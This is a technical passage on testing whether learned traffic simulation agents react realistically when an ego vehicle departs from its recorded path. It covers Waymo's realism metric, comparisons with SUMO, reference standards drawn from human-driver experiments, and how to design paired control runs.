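The last formal contest closed in May 2025, according to Waymo (2025). There is no 2026 contest, but Waymo's *Challenges* lists the leaderboards as still active. The Sim Agents leaderboard uses the 2025 version of the score, which added the red-light feature and restricted the time-to-collision feature to vehicles.

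Scores from different versions of the metric aren't comparable. The 2023 winner, described in *Multiverse Transformer* (Wang, Zhao and Yi, 2023), scored 0.517 at the time. The same model scored 0.645 after Waymo improved the calculation for collisions and road departures.

The leading entries now have very similar scores. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) reported 0.7858, the top score on the leaderboard in September 2025. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.7867, just ahead of the TrajTok model at 0.7861. Its comparison assumes a perfect red-light score for older entries that had none. The standard error on RLFTSim's validation scores is about 0.0003, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

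Both teams started from SMART, a model that chooses each agent's next short movement from a fixed vocabulary, and then trained it further with the realism score as the reward, so the score is a less independent check on their models. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that scores may be levelling off partly because of faults in the measure. Cornelisse obtained 0.82 from recorded paths, which suggests that the models' scores have little room left to rise, although that figure comes from a cleaned set of scenes. Models that let a user steer the agents' behaviour tend to score lower, and *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports 0.7145 for one of them.

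Waymo's *Sim Agents* competition originally required agents to observe the scene ten times a second. The 2024 edition allowed a *replanning interval* of up to one second, with interpolation filling in the positions between model calls. The 2025 edition requires step-by-step simulation but doesn't state a minimum rate. SMART plans in half-second pieces, and Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that this may make agents less responsive in fast-changing traffic.

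Frequent observation can even lower the score. With identical rollouts, Wayformer scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second and 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second, presumably because a model trained in open loop does worse when it has to build on its own errors more often. These scores gave an entrant with such a model good reason to make its agents observe the ego vehicle less often.

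### Who drives the ego vehicle

The ego policy and traffic model must be separate, so a developer can substitute new driving software for the ego policy, but nobody does so during scoring. The entrant supplies both parts, and the scoring software rates the ego vehicle, like every other agent, by its resemblance to the log. Wang and colleagues used the same architecture for both parts. An ego policy that imitates the log will mostly do what the recorded driver did, so the surrounding agents seldom have to respond to anything else.

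In the merge, suppose the entrant's ego vehicle waits in 29 rollouts and pulls out early in three. A follower that ignores it will hit it in those three. The follower's collision score drops from nearly 1 to 0.90, which lowers its overall score by about 0.023 because collisions have a weight of 25%. If this happens to one scored agent in twenty, the total falls by roughly 0.001. An entry at the top of the leaderboard could drop a place or two, but nobody could tell from the total whether the cause was these collisions or slightly worse lane-keeping. If the ego vehicle waits in all 32 rollouts, ignoring it doesn't lower the follower's score.

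A follower that brakes correctly in those three rollouts also scores slightly lower, because the recorded car never braked. The score cannot account for the simulated ego vehicle acting differently from the log.

Montali and colleagues used log replay to find a practical upper limit on the realism score. They submitted the recorded futures, copied 32 times, and scored 0.722, the highest figure in their table. The best real entry scored 0.645. Entrants can't replay the log because Waymo keeps the test futures secret, but the result shows that agents can get the highest score without reacting to anything.

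Where the recorded future does contain a reaction, agents have to reproduce it to score well, but the problem of hidden common causes remains.

The rules are also hard to enforce. Waymo checks the two-part split and the closed-loop requirement by hand, using code, papers and discussions with entrants. Two of the entries in the 2023 table did not separate the ego vehicle from the other agents. Another entry sampled a new future whenever it expected agents to collide. Montali and colleagues warn that this can remove collisions the ego vehicle caused, which makes the driving software look safer than it is. They suggest testing traffic models with an ego policy that the entrant doesn't control, which would come much closer to testing reactions.

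### What the score does catch

The realism score is much better at detecting traffic that doesn't move like real traffic, which is what it was designed to do. Many earlier evaluations relied on collision rates, and agents can get a perfect collision rate by never moving. Under the realism score, an agent that stands still scores close to zero on speed if its recorded counterpart was driving.

Agents that continue at their last speed and heading also do badly. In the table from Montali and colleagues, they scored 0.287 overall and 0.019 for turning speed, where the best entry scored 0.535. A tester can reasonably use the score to look for models with jerky motion, poor lane-keeping or frequent collisions before testing any ego deviation.

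Collisions and road departures make up 50% of the total score, which makes the total harder to interpret. In a scene where no recorded car collided or left the road, agents that all stopped would still get nearly all of that 50%. In Cornelisse's test, even a random policy scored 0.454.

Errors in the log also affect realism scores. Cornelisse counted a collision in 4.2% of recorded paths and a road departure in 16.3%, and considers the collisions almost certainly labelling errors. A policy that follows the recorded paths exactly, but with all those collisions and departures removed, scores only 0.72. Safer driving doesn't guarantee a higher score. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents trained mainly by driving against copies of themselves score at most 0.725, while a SMART model scores 0.755 despite more collisions.

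### How a rule-based simulator scores

SUMO is a widely used traffic simulator whose vehicles follow hand-written rules for car-following, lane changes and junctions. Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, converted Waymo's scenes into SUMO's format and ran it on the 2024 test:

| | SUMO | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 0.329 | 0.445 |
| Interaction | 0.715 | 0.805 |
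| Map | 0.759 | 0.857 |
| Total | 0.653 | 0.751 |

SUMO reached 87% of SMART's total score with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, while SMART has 8 million. That percentage makes SUMO look closer to SMART than it is if a random policy already gets more than half of SMART's score. Still, SUMO scored slightly higher on interaction than the learned model TrafficBots v1.5 (0.715 against 0.711). It was weakest on motion, which carries only 20% of the weight in the total.

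Part of SUMO's realism score comes from vehicles that cannot react to anything. Its road network has no driveways or car parks, so Liang kept vehicles stationary if they were far from any lane and moved those closer to one at their last recorded speed and turn rate. Other vehicles follow a rule that makes them brake for the vehicle in front. The total combines both kinds, so a tester can't infer from the scores of 0.653 and 0.751 which simulator's vehicles would respond better to a forced cut-in. Direct tests of reactions have ranked models differently from the realism score.

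The official test also lasts only eight seconds, so it can miss failures that happen later. When Liang extended the simulations to 60 seconds, the off-road rate was 0.7% for SUMO and 2.1% for SMART, while their collision rates were similar at 0.5% and 0.4%. About 50 seconds into one SMART simulation, cars turning left at a large junction failed to yield to oncoming traffic, and several collided.

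### Why displacement error is weaker still

An older measure, *average displacement error* (ADE), is the mean distance between an agent's simulated and recorded positions. A variant, minADE, uses only the rollout closest to the recording. Waymo also calculates minADE but doesn't count it towards the realism score.

Displacement error measures how far each agent is from its recorded trajectory, so it can penalise a correct reaction heavily. Suppose the ego vehicle merges early and the follower immediately slows from 80 to 68 km/h. After eight seconds the follower is 27 m behind its recorded position and its average error is 13 m, whereas a follower that replays its log and hits the ego vehicle has an error of zero.

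Another weakness of minADE is that it counts only the best of the 32 rollouts, so the other 31 can be arbitrarily bad. On the 2023 leaderboard that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the entry with the lowest minADE (1.08 m) scored 0.392 for realism, while the winner scored 0.517 with a minADE of 1.68 m. Montali and colleagues found that entries with lower minADE did tend to be more realistic, but they saw no such trend for plain ADE.

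A simulated car can also be far from its recorded position for harmless reasons. SUMO's minADE was 5.83 m and SMART's was 1.54 m, but Liang had to guess each vehicle's route. If the recorded car went straight and the simulated one turns right, the error grows quickly even if both drive well.

When Ahmadi and colleagues used minADE as a training reward, the model's realism score stayed at 0.780, while training on the realism score itself raised it to 0.783. They argue that once an agent is in a dangerous situation, returning abruptly to its recorded path may not be the most realistic thing to do. The same applies to a driver when another car has just cut in front.

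Computing either measure on scenes where the ego vehicle departs from the log wouldn't help, because the log doesn't show what would have happened next. A tester needs another standard for what the car behind should do.

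## Deciding what a correct response would be

Before running a test, the tester has to choose a *reference*, the standard for judging the simulated response. For the car behind in the merge, this could be anything from "it must not crash" to measurements of what real drivers do. The weaker references take little work and are always available, but the stronger ones take a lot of work to produce and don't yet exist for many manoeuvres.

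### Minimum norms

The easiest reference to build is a list of things no simulated road user should do, such as cause a collision, move in a way a real vehicle can't, or break a traffic rule. It requires no data on human responses. ReactSim-Bench, for example, relies partly on collision measures.

Collisions need some care, because the ego vehicle may have made them unavoidable. Suppose it merges $s$ metres ahead of the follower, is slower by $\Delta v$, and then holds its speed. A follower that takes $\tau$ seconds to react and can then brake at up to $b_{\max}$ avoids a crash only if

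$$s \ge \Delta v\,\tau+\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,b_{\max}}$$

With a reaction time of one second and a braking limit of 8 m/s², a follower at 80 km/h needs a gap of 3.3 m to avoid hitting an ego vehicle that merges ahead of it at 70 km/h, and 12.7 m if the ego vehicle merges at 50 km/h. If the gap is 10 m, the follower is at fault for a crash at 70 km/h but couldn't have prevented one at 50 km/h. A simulated car that reacts within 0.1 seconds would avoid both crashes, so a simple collision count would rank it above a car with human reaction times.

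Norms also permit a wide range of responses. In the 70 km/h merge, a follower that reacts after one second can avoid the crash by braking at 0.53 m/s². It would also pass if it braked at 8 m/s², 15 times as hard. If both cars are going 80 km/h, it doesn't need to brake at all. Minimum norms can therefore show that a response is unacceptable, but they can't distinguish a human response from excessive yielding.

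### Simulators with a known response rule

A tester can determine the exact correct response by using a simulator whose rule for responding is known. For example, the tester could generate logs from a simulator in which every follower obeys the IDM, train a traffic agent on them, and then impose the same merge on both the simulator and the agent. The IDM gives the correct deceleration even for merges that never occurred in the logs.

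The tester can also build a hidden common cause into the training data. With the courteous and assertive followers from the earlier example, the tester could check whether the trained agent brakes after 87.5% of forced cut-ins, the rate in the log, or after 57.5%, the correct rate. Failing this test demonstrates a fault in the agent, but passing shows only that the agent recovered this particular rule, which is weak evidence of how it would respond if trained on human drivers.

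A simulator also lets researchers *branch* a scene by running it several times up to the same moment, then giving the ego vehicle a different action each time. In *BranchDrive*, Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) built a dataset this way with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. An expert driving program with access to the simulator's internal data first completes a route. The researchers choose a moment just before the expert makes a safety-relevant manoeuvre. They then rerun the route from the start with the same map, scenario and random seed, and at the chosen moment they replace the expert with a fixed policy for 2.5 seconds. The twelve policies are accelerating straight ahead, braking, steering left and steering right, each at three strengths. Together with the original drive, they give thirteen futures for one history.

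Only 606 of the 2,467 groups of runs met every quality control requirement. The largest losses came from runs in which the vehicle hadn't received exactly the intended controls. The 606 groups contain 7,878 trajectories, but Khanzada and colleagues count each group as one independent case because its thirteen futures share a scene. They also trained classifiers to predict the coming action from the part of each rerun before the branch. The classifiers did no better than chance, so they found no sign that the reruns had already diverged in a way that depended on the action.

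The dataset's main use is to train models that predict what follows from an ego action. A model that received both the history and the action predicted the ego vehicle's path with an average error of 2.2 m, compared with 4.2 m with only the history and 4.9 m with only the action. When Khanzada and colleagues used the model to choose among the thirteen policies, a combined score for separation, progress and comfort rose from 0.536 to 0.570, while the best possible choices would have scored 0.611. They then added a safety filter, which needed a 7.5 m margin to allow for prediction errors and rejected every alternative to the expert's action.

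Khanzada and colleagues don't claim to measure exact causal effects. Rerunning a route doesn't restore the simulator's full internal state, so other cars or traffic lights may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the ego action. In the test data, 94.6% of reruns matched the original closely enough before the branch, short of their 98% target. They also selected moments when the expert visibly responded to something, so the scenes aren't a fair sample of hazards, and they don't claim that the results carry over to real roads.

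BranchDrive also isn't a ready-made reference for how surrounding agents should respond. Its prediction targets are the ego vehicle's path, displacement and comfort, its smallest distance to other road users, and the time to collision. If that distance shrinks after the ego vehicle accelerates, a tester can't tell from it whether the other car reacted. A tester might extract reactions from the relative motion of nearby vehicles, which the recordings include. But these would be the reactions of simulated traffic, and Rahmani and colleagues note that CARLA's traffic typically follows simple rules or replays recordings.

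### Comparable cases in the log

To learn about real drivers, a tester can look for logged cases in which an ego driver did what the test will now impose. *Matching* selects the logged cut-ins that happened at a similar gap and speed, and uses those followers' responses as the reference. *Reweighting* keeps all the logged cut-ins but gives more weight to those in situations where ego drivers rarely cut in. If $e(z)$ is the share of encounters in situation $z$ in which the ego driver cut in, each cut-in gets the weight $w=1/e(z)$. The estimated braking rate is then

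$$\hat R=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if follower $i$ braked and 0 if not. This is the back-door adjustment in another form, so a hidden common cause still biases it, and it still needs *overlap*: logged cut-ins in every situation the tester wants to cover.

Poor overlap can make a large log much less useful than it looks. Suppose a log contains 10,000 encounters in which the ego driver could have cut in:

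| Gap ahead of follower | Encounters | Share with a cut-in | Cut-ins | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 5,000 | 4% | 200 | 25 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 100 |
| Tight | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 1,000 |

The usual formula for the effective number of samples gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{10{,}000^2}{2{,}425{,}000}\approx 41$$

The 232 weighted cut-ins give an estimate about as precise as 41 equally weighted ones would. If the estimated braking rate is 60%, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points. Two followers carry a fifth of the total weight.

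The tester probably cares most about the tight gap, and those two followers are the only evidence about it. Even if both braked, the 95% confidence interval for the braking rate would run from 16% to 100%. At one tight cut-in per 5,000 encounters, collecting 100 would take 500,000 encounters.

Filtering real logs for comparable cases similarly leaves fewer of them. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 Waymo scenes to see whether human drivers leave less room when they cut in ahead of a Waymo car. They found 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car, with a median gap of 7.58 m, and 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars, with a median gap of 9.57 m. But the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car happened at higher speeds. When they kept only cases in which the car behind was going 40 to 65 km/h, 291 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo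 car and 1,007 ahead of human-driven cars remained, with median gaps of 7.51 m and 9.25 m.

Matching on speed alone removed 59% of the cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car. If three more variables each halved what was left, 36 cut-ins would remain. The groups probably still differ in other ways. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo car keeps a larger distance to the vehicle in front, which changes the gaps available for cutting in.

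Logged cases have the advantage of showing real drivers who face real consequences. They are most useful for catching large errors. If nearly all comparable followers in the log braked and the simulated ones hardly ever do, only a very strong hidden cause could explain the difference without an error in the simulator.

### Experiments on people

An experiment can remove hidden common causes by assigning the ego manoeuvre at random. A participant takes the place of the surrounding agent, and the experimenter controls the ego vehicle.

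Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, did this for left turns across oncoming traffic. Nineteen people in a driving simulator waited behind a truck, which then moved off and revealed an oncoming automated car 80 m away. At its initial speed, the car would arrive in either 4.5 or 5.5 seconds. It then followed one of five assigned speed profiles, and the participant decided whether to turn before or after it. Each participant faced every combination 20 times, which gave 3,800 decisions. The fitted model implies roughly these shares of turns ahead of the car for a typical participant:

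| Behaviour of the oncoming car | Arrival in 4.5 s | Arrival in 5.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates for 2 s | 13% | 48% |
| Accelerates for 1 s, then returns to its initial speed | 22% | 64% |
| Holds its speed | 25% | 67% |
| Brakes for 1 s, then returns to its initial speed | 35% | 77% |
| Brakes for 2 s | 60% | 90% |

The difference between holding speed and accelerating for one second could be due to chance, but the other differences from holding speed are clear. A tester could put a simulated left-turning car in the same scene, impose the five profiles on the ego vehicle, and compare the results with this table. If the simulated car turns equally often in all five cases, it is not responding to the ego vehicle's speed.

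A result like this may not carry over to another manoeuvre. *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) reports about 3,600 decisions by 30 people on whether to overtake a slow car with another car coming towards them. The oncoming car either held its speed or braked at 2.5 or 5 m/s² for two seconds before recovering its speed. Neither level of braking detectably changed how often people overtook, and the estimates are precise enough that an effect as large as that of brief braking in the left-turn study is unlikely. Distance may explain some of the difference, since the oncoming car was at least 240 m away when it appeared.

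In *Comparing implicit communication via longitudinal driving dynamics* (Ehrhardt, Merat and colleagues, 2024), drivers in the UK and Germany joined a motorway from a slip road while another car drove alongside. The other car then accelerated to 130 km/h, held its speed, or slowed to 50 km/h. In the German sample, participants always merged behind the accelerating car and ahead of the slowing one. Participants then drove on the motorway while another car joined from a slip road, which is close to the situation of the car behind in the running example. The study recorded ratings and the time gap to the other car, but none of these experiments measured how hard a driver brakes when another car merges 10 m ahead.

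Simulator results also have limits. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on whether people drive in simulators as they do on the road. One study found no significant difference in the following distances people chose. Another found that simulator drivers braked less, responded more slowly and were less sensitive to closing speed. People wearing virtual-reality headsets perceive distances, on average, as about three-quarters of their true size. Chen and colleagues conclude that models fitted to simulator data are safer for relative comparisons than for absolute values. A tester can therefore trust the 35-point rise from two seconds of braking more than the 60% figure itself.

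The number of decisions can also overstate the amount of evidence. With $m$ decisions from each of $k$ people, and a share $\rho$ of the variation due to differences between people, the effective number of decisions for estimating an average rate is $km/(1+(m-1)\rho)$. Even if $\rho$ is only 0.1, the 3,800 left-turn decisions give about as much information as 182 decisions from 182 different people. This matters less for comparisons between speed profiles, because every participant faced all of them.

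Road trials avoid the artificial setting of a simulator but limit what an experimenter can safely do. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field experiment in which nine drivers followed an automated car that used either a human driver's speed profile or its own. That design can separate reactions to how the car drives from reactions to the fact that it is automated. But cutting in 3 m ahead of an unsuspecting driver at 80 km/h would be irresponsible, so a simulator is the only realistic way to test responses to the most dangerous manoeuvres.

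### Ratings of plausibility

A cheaper method is to show people simulated scenes and ask whether the road users behave plausibly. ReactDrive, a benchmark for models that generate driving video, includes human ratings of this kind.

People can notice odd behavior that outcome measures miss. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, put pairs of drivers in linked simulators and told them they would meet only each other. In half of each participant's trials, the other car was automated. Collisions occurred in about 1% of trials with a human partner and 3% with the automated one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yet 13 of the 20 participants noticed that some cars behaved differently, and participants spent longer looking at the automated car.

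But people's ratings may reflect how they would like others to drive. In both of Ehrhardt and colleagues' samples, participants on the motorway rated a merging car that slowed down as more cooperative and less critical than one that held its speed or accelerated. *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?* (2023) also found that cooperative braking by a merging car could raise trust. If raters reward courtesy, a simulator whose drivers always give way could score very well.

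People's ratings can also conflict with their behaviour. In the left-turn experiment, two seconds of braking by the oncoming car led the most people to turn ahead of it. This braking also drew by far the most complaints that the car was confusing or unintuitive, mostly from people who had decided to wait.

A more basic limitation is that ratings of single scenes can't show whether each response occurs at the right rate. When a car cuts in, the follower could plausibly brake or not brake. Someone who watches a few clips can't tell how often followers should brake, so ratings are unlikely to reveal the error that a hidden common cause produces.

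### Why the reference should be a distribution

Real drivers differ too much for any single response to be the correct one. Chen and colleagues had 63 people drive on a simulated motorway with varying shares of automated trucks. Differences between drivers accounted for 52% to 77% of the variation in the main outcomes. If half of all drivers brake at 4 m/s² in some situation and the other half don't brake, the average is 2 m/s², a rate at which none of them brakes. The average also leaves out the drivers who don't brake, who are the most likely to expose a fault in the ego vehicle's software.

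In the left-turn experiment, when the approaching car was 5.5 seconds away and braked for two seconds, most people who turned ahead of it decided within the first second, but a smaller group took much longer. A simulated driver with the average decision time would fall between the two groups.

A tester should therefore compare the share of agents that brake, and the spread of their reaction times and decelerations, with the same quantities in the reference. The variation should also have the same source as in the reference. If drivers differ persistently from one another, a simulated driver who is assertive at the start of a rollout should usually still be assertive at the end.

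The reference distribution depends on where the data come from. The UK participants in Ehrhardt and colleagues' study were less predictable than the German ones, and some of them merged ahead of the accelerating car or behind the slowing one. Culture may have contributed, but the two groups also drove on opposite sides of the road, with different speed limits, slip-road layouts and simulators, so Ehrhardt and colleagues analysed the samples separately. Whatever the cause, a tester can't assume that a reference from Germany holds in the UK.

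It is less clear how much drivers change their behaviour when they know a car is automated. Alhuraish and colleagues found smaller gaps ahead of the Waymo car. But in the overtaking experiment, participants behaved the same whether they thought the oncoming car was automated or controlled by the experimenter. Mohammad and colleagues point out that people accepted smaller gaps with automated cars in two earlier studies that told them how such cars behave, while studies that didn't tell them found no difference. Ehrhardt and colleagues' German participants kept a greater distance from cars labelled as automated in one of the two situations.

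The way an automated car drives can affect how people respond to it, even when they don't know it is automated. Of the 13 people who noticed a difference in the linked simulators, five said they responded by taking the initiative and seven said they became more cautious. These changes could cancel out in an average. A tester should therefore prefer data in which the ego vehicle looked and drove much like the one in the test, and should expect to update the reference as people get used to automated cars.

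Traffic averages can also change without anyone responding differently. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the share of following time that people spent at gaps below 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1% as automated trucks became more common. It fell because people kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars and were behind a truck more often, not because they changed how they followed either one. A reference for the response to a merging vehicle should therefore specify the vehicle's type.

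### Choosing a reference for the claim

The choice of reference depends on what the tester wants to claim:

| Claim | Suitable reference |
|---|---|
| The agent avoids clearly unacceptable behaviour | Minimum norms |
| The training method can recover a response to an intervention | A simulator with a known rule |
| The agent responds like real drivers to a common ego action | Comparable logged cases, if there are enough |
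| The agent responds like real drivers to a rare or carefully timed ego action | An experiment that assigns the action |
| People find the agent's behaviour believable | Ratings |

A tester can then proceed as follows:

1. Write down the ego manoeuvre, the response to be measured, the place and the kind of ego vehicle. "The car behind brakes as UK drivers do when an unmarked car merges 10 m ahead at 80 km/h" is specific enough to test.
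2. Apply the minimum norms to every rollout, leaving out crashes that a driver with human reaction times couldn't have avoided.
3. Count the comparable cases in the log and calculate the effective number after weighting. Don't rely on these cases if the ego drivers probably chose their moment by watching the follower.
4. If the log isn't adequate, look for an experiment on the same manoeuvre or run one. Estimating a braking rate to within 10 percentage points takes up to about 96 drivers with one cut-in each. Repeating the cut-in with the same drivers adds less information, and they will start to expect it.
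5. Set the tolerance before seeing the results, and make it no narrower than the uncertainty in the reference. If the reference is 60% give or take 15 points, a simulated braking rate of 72% is no evidence of a fault.
6. If no adequate reference exists, run the driving software against followers that range from very assertive to very accommodating. If it passes or fails with all of them, the verdict doesn't depend on the missing reference. If the verdict changes, report the braking rate at which it does, so that a later experiment can settle the matter.

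## Running the test with and without an ego deviation

Once the tester has a reference, the test compares *paired runs*. The tester simulates one scene many times with the ego vehicle on its recorded path and many times with an ego deviation, keeps everything else the same, and compares what a particular surrounding agent does. Rahmani and colleagues list counterfactual validity among the requirements that earlier surveys left out. The parts of a sound procedure exist, but researchers developed most of them for other purposes.

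### Choosing scenes

The deviation has to be able to affect another road user, which in the running example is the car behind in the main lane. The tester should name this *target* before running the model, because anyone who looks for a reaction afterwards will usually find some car that happened to brake. The tester can choose the target using the log, the map and a projection of where everyone would be if they carried on as recorded, but shouldn't use the tested model's output.

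A workable rule is to keep scenes in which a target would come into conflict with the deviating ego vehicle if the target replayed its log. Zhang and colleagues use a rule of this kind in ReactSim-Bench. These scenes all demand a reaction, so the test also needs some in which the deviation leaves plenty of room, to show whether agents brake when they don't need to.

### Choosing the deviation

The ego vehicle can depart from the log in timing (merging two seconds early), in lateral position (drifting towards the next lane) or in direction (turning where the recorded driver went straight). Timing deviations are the easiest to interpret because the ego vehicle stays on the path the recorded driver took and only its speed changes.

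The deviation has to be drivable. If the ego vehicle jumps sideways by a whole lane between two frames, the test shows how agents respond to something that can't happen on a road. Fixed limits on acceleration and curvature help but may not be enough. ReactSim-Bench, for example, flags surrounding vehicles whose path curves by more than 0.3 per metre (a turning radius of 3.3 m). At 80 km/h, a car on such a curve would need a sideways acceleration of 148 m/s², about 15 times gravity. A limit on sideways acceleration works better for the ego path. At 80 km/h, a limit of 4 m/s² would allow a curvature of only 0.008 per metre.

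The tester should also state how far the deviation lies from the log's support. One way is to describe each merge by a few numbers $x_j$, such as the gap, the closing speed and the follower's speed, and to calculate its distance from each logged merge $m$:

$$D_m=\sqrt{\sum_j\left(\frac{x_j-x_{mj}}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of that quantity in the log. The tester might count a deviation as within support if at least ten logged merges have a distance below 1. The tester should report results from inside and outside support separately, because a wrong response inside support means the model failed to learn from examples it had, while one outside support means it failed to extrapolate.

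Finally, the deviation should require a reaction but leave a collision avoidable. For example, the ego vehicle might merge 10 m ahead of a follower travelling at 80 km/h and hold its speed for the remaining six seconds of the rollout. If it merges at more than 74 km/h, a follower that doesn't react won't reach it before the rollout ends. If it merges at less than 55 km/h, a follower that reacts after one second and brakes at 8 m/s² will still hit it. Speeds between these limits require a reaction that a human driver could manage.

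### The control run

Comparing the deviation with an ordinary rollout, in which the traffic model drives every agent, including the ego vehicle, changes both the ego vehicle's path and what controls it. Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Simulation* that the change of control can disturb the traffic on its own.

The test used three models and 4,393 Waymo scenes. In one set of rollouts the model drove every road user, and in the other the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path while the model drove the rest. Replaying the recorded path shouldn't make the traffic less realistic. Yet the realism score fell by more than 0.05, either for all agents or for all except the ego vehicle, in 35.6% of scenes for GUMP, 16.7% for TrafficBots v1.5 and 0.6% for SMART. GUMP had a higher overall realism score than TrafficBots (0.702 against 0.662), so a higher overall score did not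 mean fewer of these drops.

In one scene tested by Schofield and colleagues, the recorded driver stopped when the light turned yellow, but TrafficBots had the ego vehicle pass through the junction without slowing. When they forced the ego vehicle to stop as recorded, the car behind failed to react and drove into it. They suggest that models trained by simulating all road users together come to depend on controlling all of them. SMART learned to predict the next movement from recorded histories, so its training already involved road users it didn't control.

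The control run should replay the ego vehicle's log through the same external controller that imposes the deviation in the test run, with the same map, traffic lights, initial history and replanning interval. The ego path is then identical in both runs until the deviation starts. Any systematic difference in the surrounding agents' behaviour between the runs before that moment points to a fault in the set-up or to agents reacting too early, which needs a separate check.

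ReactSim-Bench compares runs in which the model controls every agent, including the ego vehicle, with runs in which the ego vehicle is controlled externally and deviates from the log. The difference between the two sets combines the effect of external control with the response to the deviation. Separating these effects would require a control set in which the externally controlled ego vehicle replays the log.

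If the car behind often hits the ego vehicle in the control run, where the ego vehicle follows its log, the tester should find out why before trying any deviation.

### Why equal random seeds do not keep rollouts aligned

Learned traffic models usually choose movements at random according to calculated probabilities, so two rollouts of the same scene differ even without an ego deviation. Giving both runs of a pair the same *random seed*, the number that fixes the computer's sequence of random draws, does not reliably isolate the response to the deviation, because the same draw can select a different movement once the probabilities change even slightly.

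Suppose a distant car keeps its speed if a random draw is below 0.70 and brakes otherwise. In the control run the draw is 0.69, so the car keeps its speed. In the deviation run the ego vehicle's new position lowers the threshold to 0.68, a negligible change, but the same draw now makes the car brake. Its neighbours then face a different scene, and the differences spread. Later draws may also go to different agents if a car has left the map in one run but not in the other.

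A single pair of rollouts therefore can't show the effect of the deviation, so the tester has to compare how often an event occurs across many rollouts in each condition. Using the same seeds does no harm and may reduce noise in the first moments after the deviation. If a model draws a goal or driving style for each agent at the start, the tester can also hold that draw fixed across the pair, so that a driver who is assertive in one rollout is also assertive in the other.

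Running the control twice with different seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. If a car yields 12% of the time and each set has 32 rollouts, the two rates for a scene will differ by about 6 percentage points on average, even with no change in the ego vehicle.

The random seed used in training can also affect results. In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of a motion prediction model on the same data with different seeds, then measured which surrounding road users improved each copy's predictions. A single copy gave nearly the same result each time they ran it, but the five copies disagreed with one another almost as much as random guesses would. If traffic agents vary in the same way, a paired test on one trained model is weak evidence about other models with the same design. The tester needs several trained copies to make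 a claim about a design or a training method.

### Measuring the response

Let $i$ stand for the scene, $r$ for one of its $R$ rollouts, and $c$ for the condition, with 0 for the control and 1 for the deviation. Let $Y_{irc}$ be 1 if the target yields and 0 if not. The change in the yielding rate is

$$\hat p_{ic}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_r Y_{irc},\qquad d_i=\hat p_{i1}-\hat p_{i0},\qquad \bar d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i$$

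where $n$ is the number of scenes. The tester has to decide beforehand what counts as yielding. It could mean slowing by at least 0.5 m/s² for half a second, for instance. A threshold of 1 m/s² would miss some perfectly good responses, since a follower can deal with the merge at 70 km/h by braking at 0.53 m/s².

The *onset delay* is the time from the moment $t^{\text{dev}}$ at which the ego vehicle has visibly left its recorded path to the moment the target starts to brake:

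$$L_{ir}=t^{\text{brake}}_{ir}-t^{\text{dev}}_i$$

"Visibly" also needs a numerical threshold, such as 0.3 m to the side or 0.5 m/s in speed. Targets that never brake have no delay to measure, and if the tester leaves them out, a model in which one follower in ten reacts quickly will look better than one in which nine in ten react slightly later. It is safer to plot $G_c(t)$, the share of rollouts in which braking has begun within $t$ seconds, and to compare $G_1(t)$ with $G_0(t)$. Observing the scene only every half second adds a quarter of a second to the delay on average, even if the model responds at the first opportunity.

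The change in deceleration compares the hardest braking in each condition:

$$B_{irc}=\max_t\frac{v_{irc}(t)-v_{irc}(t+h)}{h},\qquad \Delta B_i=\frac{1}{R}\sum_r\left(B_{ir1}-B_{ir0}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the target's speed and $h$ is a short interval, such as half a second. Calculating deceleration from one frame to the next is risky for models that build paths from short fixed movements. A drop of 0.5 m/s between frames a tenth of a second apart gives a deceleration of 5 m/s², but the same drop measured over half a second gives only 1 m/s².

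Two further measures describe how dangerous the encounter became. The smallest gap is $g^{\min}=\min_t g(t)$, where $g$ is the distance between the two vehicles' outlines. *Time to collision* is how long they would take to meet at their current speeds, and it exists only while the target is closing in:

$$\mathrm{TTC}(t)=\frac{g(t)}{v_{\text{target}}(t)-v_{\text{ego}}(t)}$$

In the merge at 70 km/h, the time to collision starts at 3.6 seconds. If both cars are going 80 km/h, there is no time to collision however small the gap, so the tester also needs to measure the smallest gap. The formula for time to collision also assumes that one vehicle follows the other, so the smallest gap is the safer choice at a crossing. Zhang and colleagues calculate time to collision only if the ego vehicle is ahead of the target, overlaps it sideways and points in roughly the same direction.

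When the ego vehicle deviates, the gap and the time to collision will change even if the target does not react. To measure the effect of the target's reaction, the tester can add a run in which the ego vehicle deviates and the target replays its log. In the 70 km/h merge, the gap to the replayed car falls to zero. If the gap to the learned agent never falls below 6 m, the agent's reaction has increased the minimum gap by 6 m.

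### Dose and response

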